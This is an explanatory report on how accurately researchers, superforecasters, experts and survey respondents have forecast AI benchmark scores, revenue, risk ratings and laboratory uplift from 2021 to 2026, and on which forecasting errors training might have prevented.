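To put his own forecasts on record, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group in July 2022 forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. They listed factors that might matter, looked up facts, made initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them.

For MATH, they considered ways to improve on Minerva, such as training on more mathematics or choosing better among a model's attempted answers, and estimated how many points each might add. This suggested a score of about 71% if a large company tried. They also extrapolated from the record score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would have reached 85% by June 2023 at that rate. Progress on earlier benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so they assumed 60% of that pace, which also gave 71%. They allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, because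 relevant papers appeared only once or twice a year.

Steinhardt then compared his forecast with the one on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many volunteers. The Metaculus median was 74%, so he raised his own to 73%. The best score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. For MMLU, his median was 82%, and he had given a 66% chance to the actual result or a lower one.

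A year later, he checked his reasoning and found that most of the improvements he had listed had happened, with roughly the effects he expected. But he had been right partly because errors in his list cancelled out. He had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and some of the MATH gain probably came from a technique he hadn't had in mind.

In the same month, the Hypermind median was 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The final MATH score was within the forecasters' range, but the MMLU score was far above its range for the second year running. Steinhardt said at the time that 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would have given about 74%. Seeing this required knowledge of the models, but not unusual skill in probability.

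Steinhardt ranked all the forecasters whose predictions he could compare:

1. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament
4. Hypermind forecasters

The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and the records on both were achieved with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The top two places are not independent, because Steinhardt had adjusted his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt placed its superforecasters and experts in the middle of the ranking by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024, rather than with actual results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

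Steinhardt's two percentiles are also weak evidence of calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both outcomes fall in the middle half of the distribution only a quarter of the time, and someone whose distributions were much too wide would see it more often. His results are encouraging mainly because his medians were close to the outcomes and other research groups could easily copy the exercise.

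In larger samples, Metaculus looks good but not exceptional. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones about AI, and finds that the site's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Alexander cites another analysis, in which the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus with a simple formula based on past frequencies. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may have posed harder questions about it.

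Researchers who score their own forecasts don't always do as well as Steinhardt. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of predictions about AI, slightly better than chance. The forecasts were best in areas Brundage knew well and where there was a numerical trend to extend. They were worse where Brundage had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a topic was "hot".

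### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a more direct comparison of general forecasting skill with knowledge of a field. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They answered up to 172 questions and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers.

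Four of those answers were about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
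| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. This gap is more informative than the percentages themselves, because a forecaster who predicts a score has to spread probability over many values, and even a sensible forecast may give the right one a modest share. The olympiad question, however, had only two possible outcomes, since AI would either reach gold by that date or not. A person who gives 2.3% to something that happens has made a serious error unless they make many such forecasts and are nearly always right.

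Some of the superforecasters' error came from not following the field. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later round, so they seem to have been willing to update once they learned of this result, but a person working in AI would have known about it from the start.

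Arguments changed people's views less than news did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides discussed the long-run threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

### Did the experts know more or just expect more?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. So people with a strong forecasting record but no specialist knowledge kept up with specialists across a range of subjects, but fell behind them on AI.

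The experts may have been more accurate about AI because they understood it better, or because they were more optimistic about technology in general. On two climate questions, experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but they were further from the truth. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to reach 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

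In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People may go into a field because they believe in its prospects, or may come to believe in them by working there. If this optimism explains the difference between the groups, the AI experts were right because their field happened to speed up, and they could be too optimistic if it slowed down. The four AI results cannot show whether the experts' accuracy came from optimism or from knowledge of the field. Steinhardt's criticism of the MMLU forecast is a small piece of evidence for knowledge, because he gave a specific technical reason why the forecast was too low before the result was known.

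Neither kind of skill enabled individual forecasters in the tournament to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for MATH scores. Extending the trend was better but still required judgment, because without Steinhardt's adjustment the MATH trend pointed to 85% when the actual score was 69.6%.

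The tournament therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for predicting AI progress. Superforecasters did better than biologists at predicting the result of the trial described earlier, which tested how much people gained from using AI in laboratory biology. That result depended on more than how capable the models were. General forecasting skill may help most with questions of that kind, and least with predicting how high the next model will score.

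### A handful of separate surprises

Few AI experts took part in the tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists only nine who answered a question about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 32 to 34 superforecasters. If a similar number of experts answered the benchmark questions, two or three unusually optimistic people could account for much of the experts' lead.

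There are also fewer independent outcomes here than there seem to be. MATH and MMLU appear in Steinhardt's contest, in his own forecasts and in the tournament. Better language models raised scores on both, and on QuALITY, and then made olympiad gold possible. ChatGPT met five of the nine milestones that researchers in 2022 had forecast too late. A forecaster who underestimated language models that summer was therefore bound to miss nearly all of these questions, and would have looked brilliant on all of them by overestimating language models instead.

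If progress on language models had stalled at the end of 2022, MATH scores would have stayed near 50%, no system would have won olympiad gold, and the superforecasters would probably have beaten the experts on all four questions. The ranking would have reversed without any change in the forecasters' skills or reasoning. Researchers need results from periods when progress varied to tell whether experts are better at forecasting AI or just happened to be right about one large surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

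## Have forecasts of AI progress made since 2024 been more accurate?

Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were much more accurate than the best-documented ones from before ChatGPT. In the largest survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and between 7 and 20 percentage points off on the other three. But many forecasts for 2026 were too low again, and AI systems have already reached scores that a panel of experts did not expect until 2030.

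Forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did, and expected AI to help beginners in a biology laboratory much more than it did.

### The 2025 survey

Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people how AI would progress by the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results and found that 73% of the respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 had put the date at 2047.

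Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would have reached on a benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
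| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI system is given at the start, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. The second starting scores, in brackets, are from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was still open.

Two of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two newer, untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and result come from somewhat different tests.

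More than a third of the people who answered each benchmark question also gave an 80% interval. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected with perfect calibration. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench. But the survey's 684 intervals were for only five results, so another surprising result or two would have made the same people look overconfident. The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

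### Comparing the misses on a fair scale

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far a benchmark forecast missed. An AI system that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its failures, which is usually harder than improving from 50% to 55%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks the system gets right to tasks it gets wrong, account for this difference. On this scale, going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.2, and going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.7.

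Cybench scores rose from 35% to 82%, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds. The respondents had forecast 62%, a gain of 1.1. SWE-bench scores rose from o3's 71.7% to 80.9%, a gain of 0.5. The respondents had forecast 88%, a gain of 1.1. They expected about the same progress on both benchmarks, but Cybench improved about twice as fast as they expected and SWE-bench about half as fast.

These errors partly cancel out. Across the four benchmarks that use percentages, the total gain was about a quarter larger than the respondents had forecast. Like the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, they predicted the overall pace of progress fairly well but were much less accurate about where it would happen.

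Errors in some of the starting scores affect the comparison. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that the survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain of 1.1 in log-odds, they would have forecast 71%, and their error would have been 11 percentage points instead of 20.

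For SWE-bench, the organisers did not count o3's 71.7%, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed only one. Under those rules, the best score at the end of 2024 was 62%. Respondents expected a gain of 1.5 from that baseline, but the actual gain was about 1.0, so they still overestimated progress. An AI lab that runs its own forecasts could avoid this kind of error by checking the current record, and the rules behind it, before asking for predictions.

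### What o3 did to the FrontierMath forecast

The survey's apparently most accurate forecast, 40% for FrontierMath against a result of 40.7%, combines answers from two groups whose medians were both wrong. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. By scoring 24%, o3 exceeded the first group's forecast for the end of 2025 before that year had begun.

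About two thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement. If the survey had closed about a month earlier, just before the announcement, its forecast for FrontierMath would have been roughly 10%, a miss almost as bad as the 2022 forecast for MATH. The 2025 respondents looked unusually good because of when the announcement came, just as the timing of a Google announcement had made the MATH forecasters look unusually bad.

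The second group may have reacted too strongly to o3. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and o3's best score in Epoch AI's own tests was closer to 19%. Epoch AI's measurements also decided the final result, so the people who extended the trend from 24% probably started too high.

### Risk ratings and revenue

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. At the time, the company rated its models in four areas on a scale from low to critical.

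| Would OpenAI's rating rise? | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three forecasts that have resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the 0 to 1 scale, about the same as always forecasting 50%. Most of the error comes from the question about biological and similar weapons, and its result is debatable. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would not be able to score the question. The organisers later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of a high rating. Without this question, the average would be 0.14. A lab that forecasts its own risk ratings will have the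 same problem whenever it rewrites its safety framework.

The respondents' largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained that figure.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey put the companies' current revenue at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Respondents forecast that revenue would reach 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, roughly halving the error in proportional terms. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

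The forecasters overestimated, however, how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in AI forecasting, finished third in the 2025 survey and discussed her results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low, as were the other respondents'. Her high rank suggests most of her benchmark errors were small.

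In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year, including one about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest measured by then was just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra forecast 24 in case progress was speeding up.

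Within two months, she had concluded that this was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that she changed her mind because METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

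That guess may be impossible to check. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because few of its tasks were hard enough to show what the model could not do. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. A lab that wants to score its forecasts a year from now needs tests hard enough to measure its next model.

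Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be wrong about one of them. One was writing from scratch a paper that a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would accept. AI's mathematical results later in the year make this the most likely of the five predictions to be wrong.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more dramatic forecast. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Revenue was the exception, since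 OpenAI earned slightly more than predicted.

People who make bold public predictions about AI usually expect too much. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found that they mostly overestimated progress. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. Another predicted that AI would score 75% on a very hard general exam, but the best score was 37%. Taylor points out a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make predictions that others notice.

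*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared surveys, expert panels and Todd's own forecasts with the results and reached the opposite conclusion. The two reviews are compatible because Taylor mostly reviewed predictions from people who had volunteered a striking opinion, while Todd looked mainly at people who had answered a set list of questions. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what they predicted for six months ahead usually happened within six to 18 months.

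### How much AI helped in the laboratory

In contrast to the benchmark results, nearly everyone expected too much of AI in a trial of its help with laboratory biology, though superforecasters predicted the outcome better than biologists did. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the language models available in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many beginners would complete all three main tasks.

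| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts were between those of the other two groups. With so few forecasters, the differences between these groups could be due to chance. The study's result is also imprecise, because only five people succeeded in one study group and four in the other. Still, such a low result would be unlikely if the AI group's true success rate were above about 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too high.

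The superforecasters did better mainly because they knew how badly beginners do in a laboratory. They were no better than the virologists at predicting the effect of AI itself. Their median forecasts implied that AI would add 8 percentage points to the success rate, doubling it, while the virologists' implied that it would add 10 points, raising the rate by a third. AI made no detectable difference, so the virologists were arguably closer in proportional terms. The study is therefore good evidence that general forecasters can estimate a base rate better than specialists, but weak evidence that they understand AI better.

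A lab can't judge forecasts of dangerous capabilities by benchmark scores alone. The 2025 survey's respondents underestimated the chance that OpenAI would rate its models as highly helpful with biological weapons, and Epoch AI mentions an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biology. But beginners in a real laboratory gained much less from AI than forecasters expected. A model can score well on a test of a procedure without enabling a beginner to carry it out in eight weeks.

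### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the largest regular survey of expert forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who have answered new questions roughly every month since June 2025. They include highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in a short questionnaire.

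The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for the panel yet, and most of its questions will not resolve for years. But events have already overtaken some of the forecasts.

| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? | August–September 2025 | 60% | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
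| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The first forecast was right but not very informative. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An expert who had said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16 (on the 0 to 1 scale), and would have got the same score for a solution in 2039. If the experts thought the problem equally likely to be solved in any year, their 60% implied about a 6% chance in the first year. They probably thought a solution that year even less likely, since they expected AI to improve. A lab needs to know whether a capability will arrive with its next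 model or in 14 years, and a single forecast for 2040 doesn't distinguish between the two.

Other forecasters had also thought a solution was far away. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The panel's experts at least disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability below 30% and another quarter gave one above 81%, so some were much less surprised than others.

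The panel's forecasts for nearer dates are a better test. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

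That is less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers for the best model, so a few lucky answers could make a good forecast look terrible. Even so, a forecaster who knew how small the test was should have allowed for large jumps.

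The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's forecasts of time horizons. This time the question was about the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the 50% horizon and therefore easier to measure. The longest 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

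The experts' forecast almost exactly matches the long-run trend. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would grow from 1.5 hours in April to roughly 3.4 hours in December. One new model accounted for nearly all of that expected growth in under three weeks. The question resolves at the end of the year, but the final figure will very likely be higher than the forecast.

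The experts' longer forecast was harder to justify. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, although the same trend would get there in the second half of 2027, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply. The superforecasters' date was 2028. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in the 2022 tournament, but they had also changed their minds more since the previous summer about AI's likely impact on society. In some respects, they were therefore catching up with the experts or overtaking them.

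The exact wording of the questions will matter when the Forecasting Research Institute scores its expert panel. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Anyone who correctly expected the government to intervene soon will therefore get no credit for this order.

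### Skill, selection or steady trends?

Forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate in 2025 than in 2022, but the improvement had disappeared by 2026. In log-odds, the forecast for MATH in June 2022 was off by 1.9. The largest miss in the 2025 survey, on Cybench, was 1.0. For 2026, Cotra forecast about 80% on FrontierMath by December, but the best score was already 94% in September, a miss of 1.4. In August 2025, Todd had forecast 32% for the same date, a miss of 3.5. These are only two people's forecasts, and log-odds magnify small differences near 100%. But both had followed AI closely, and Todd had been more optimistic than most of the expert panel.

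Forecasts for the same benchmark depended heavily on who was asked. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by December 2025. More than six months later, the typical member of the expert panel expected less than Todd's 32% by December 2026, despite having more information and a later deadline. Some panelists may have started from Epoch AI's lower measurement of o3, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

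Professional knowledge doesn't explain the gap either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. A more likely explanation is that AI Digest's readers expected fast progress in general, and progress was fast. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later. But nine in ten respondents expected it by 2040, so the survey included hardly any real sceptics to compare them with.

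Steady trends also helped, because a person who extended recent progress could forecast well in 2025, at least after the announcement of o3. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Cotra made a similar compromise a year later. Their forecasts were too low because progress stayed fast or accelerated, but they would have looked appropriately cautious if it had slowed down.

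There is less evidence that forecasters have become more skilful. Some forecasters with good reputations did well in the 2025 survey. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting competitions, came 14th. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three AI Futures Project staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But these are only the people Epoch AI chose to name or who agreed to share their results, and luck could have a large effect on rankings based on about ten questions in a single year.

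AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, with questions covering the rest of the year. If many of the people who ranked highly for 2025 do so again in a year of much faster progress, that would be good evidence of skill. If the most optimistic respondents rank highest instead, the 2025 results will look more like luck, with one group's expectations happening to match the pace of progress.

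## Which of these errors could training have prevented?

Training could have prevented some errors in past AI forecasts, such as predicting a score above the possible maximum, and reduced others, especially ranges that were too narrow. But it could not have given forecasters the results that AI companies had not yet published. The lesson to start from past frequencies may have made some AI forecasts worse, although it is the lesson most closely linked to accuracy in political forecasting.

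| Error | Example | Closest lesson in training |
|---|---|---|
| Range too narrow | 2022 forecasts of MATH scores | Calibration practice |
| Out-of-date starting point | Superforecasters who missed the Minerva result | Hunting for the right information |
| Visible trend not extended | Cybench in 2025 | Historical trends |
| Limit ignored | RE-Bench forecasts above the maximum | Best and worst cases |
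| Wrong guess about what companies would publish | Cybench in 2025 | Power players and institutions |
| Misleading reference class | Cost of training AI models | Comparison classes |

Nobody has repeated these forecasts with trained people. The main evidence about what caused the errors is what forecasters wrote at the time, but only a few dozen of the 421 people in AI Digest's 2025 survey explained their answers.

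### Ranges that were too narrow

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the 2021 forecasting contest, thinks calibration practice helped him. In 2022, his central forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the 80% forecast by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the experts' 95th percentile, the score they gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded, was 95%, while Steinhardt's was 97.5%, which allowed for half as many wrong answers. A year later, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the result would be above the experts' figure and a 7% chance that it would be above his. Steinhardt attributes the difference mainly to practice, because most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

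That is one person's explanation of one forecast, and he checked it against another forecast, not an actual result. Feedback seems to have helped Metaculus users less, although they can see how their forecasts score. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions about AI. About eight of the results should have fallen in the middle half of the predicted range, but only two did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated site would do this badly about once in 500 tries. Both were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, where extending a steady trend works well.

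People can also give good ranges without training. Alexander checked the combined 90% ranges of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and found only one error, which was that they had been 90% sure AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. In the 2022 survey, eight milestones fell outside the ranges. AI researchers probably did not become so much worse at judging uncertainty in six years. Ranges that are wide enough for one period can be too narrow when progress speeds up, and practice on questions from the slower period would not reveal the problem.

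Practice on questions about AI itself might work better than practice on trivia. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions on what AI systems would be able to do in the coming years. Readers give a probability for half of the questions and a 90% range for the other half. They can compare their answers with other people's, and Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how accurate their predictions had been so far. He complains that people with confident opinions about AI usually make claims too vague for any result to refute, such as that AI can never reason.

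About 15 ranges are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has less than a 2% chance of getting 12 or more of the 15 right. But someone whose ranges contain it 80% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting 13 or more right, and so looking well calibrated. Forecasts about AI also tend to miss together, so 15 of them provide less evidence than answers to 15 unrelated trivia questions, and yearly feedback is slow to accumulate.

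Even effective practice would have left large errors. After the Hubbard course, the Canadian analysts' 90% intervals still contained the true value only about 70% of the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, forecasters in the 2021 contest thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The result was 50.3%, and a forecaster's range would have had to be several times wider to include it.

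### Out-of-date starting points

The superforecasters who missed Minerva in the tournament's first round could have corrected their error with a search. Google had published the model's MATH score by the time most of them answered, and the Good Judgment Project's course taught people to look for the right information. But they had many questions to answer, and Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time, which a course can't fix. A lab could do more by requiring every forecast to state the current record and the date someone last checked it.

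But knowing the record was not enough to correct the forecasts. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts in the later round, yet in 2023 Metaculus forecasters still gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would be above the superforecasters' new 95th percentile.

Correcting a starting point can even make a forecast worse. Some people in the 2025 survey started from an Amazon coding agent's SWE-bench score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had since scored 71.7%. Epoch AI thinks this happened because the organisers updated the figures several weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was still too high, and it would probably have been even higher if everyone had started from the newer score, because the older one partly offset their excessive optimism about progress.

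The outdated revenue figure and the growth forecast were both too low. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, which was too slow even from the right starting figure. A careful forecaster could have looked for a newer starting figure, but would still have had to estimate the next year's growth.

Sometimes the evidence needed to estimate a forecast's starting point does not exist yet. The AI 2027 scenario began with an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI companies' software research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project later lowered that estimate, and says this is the main reason the measured speed-up at the end of 2025 was behind the scenario. In its discussion of the grades, the group explains that it published the scenario before METR released a study suggesting that AI tools could slow programmers down. Better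 research habits would not have uncovered an unpublished study, but calibration training might have persuaded the group to give a wider range for the starting value and carry that uncertainty through the rest of the forecast.

### Trends and limits

Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecast partly to forecasters who, instead of extending the existing trend, wrote that the benchmark was hard without explaining how this led to their number. Training addresses this kind of error most directly. The first version of the Good Judgment Project's probability course taught people to use historical trends cautiously, under the letter H in its acronym. *Developing expert political judgment* shows that by the third season, H stood for hunting for information. A course for AI researchers should probably restore the lesson on historical trends.

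But people who relied on past rates of improvement still made different forecasts for RE-Bench, apparently because they used different data. On SWE-bench, thinking about trends may have led people to forecast too high a score. Some argued that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Since o3 had reached 72%, they expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, but the best score was 80.9%.

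Epoch AI considers that argument broadly right and is unsure why it failed. Errors in the benchmark's questions probably don't explain the shortfall, because they affect only 5 to 10% of the problems. The best system also hadn't reached the limit of what models could solve, because the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI doesn't think this miss should lead forecasters as a whole to change their approach much. A lab that revised its training after every wrong forecast would sometimes discard good methods because of bad luck.

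The RE-Bench forecasts above the maximum are a clearer mistake. The survey gave respondents enough information to work out the highest possible score on each of the benchmark's seven tasks. These maximums range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82, so no AI system could score more than 1.82 overall. Some respondents forecast higher scores. Their explanations suggested to Epoch AI that they had not considered the maximums, though they may instead have disputed them.

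The Good Judgment Project's scenario training, which taught people to consider the best and worst cases, could have caught this error. So could an online form that displayed the maximum and flagged any answer above it, and the form would also work for people who had forgotten their training. Either remedy would have improved individual forecasts more than the group's median, which at 1.1 was already close to the result of 1.13.

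### Guessing what companies would publish

A benchmark forecast is often also a forecast about whether anyone will report the score. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that was good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. Companies were less reluctant than these respondents expected. The same assumption may have slightly lowered forecasts of OpenAI's risk rating for biological and similar weapons, but Epoch AI thinks those forecasts were low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge.

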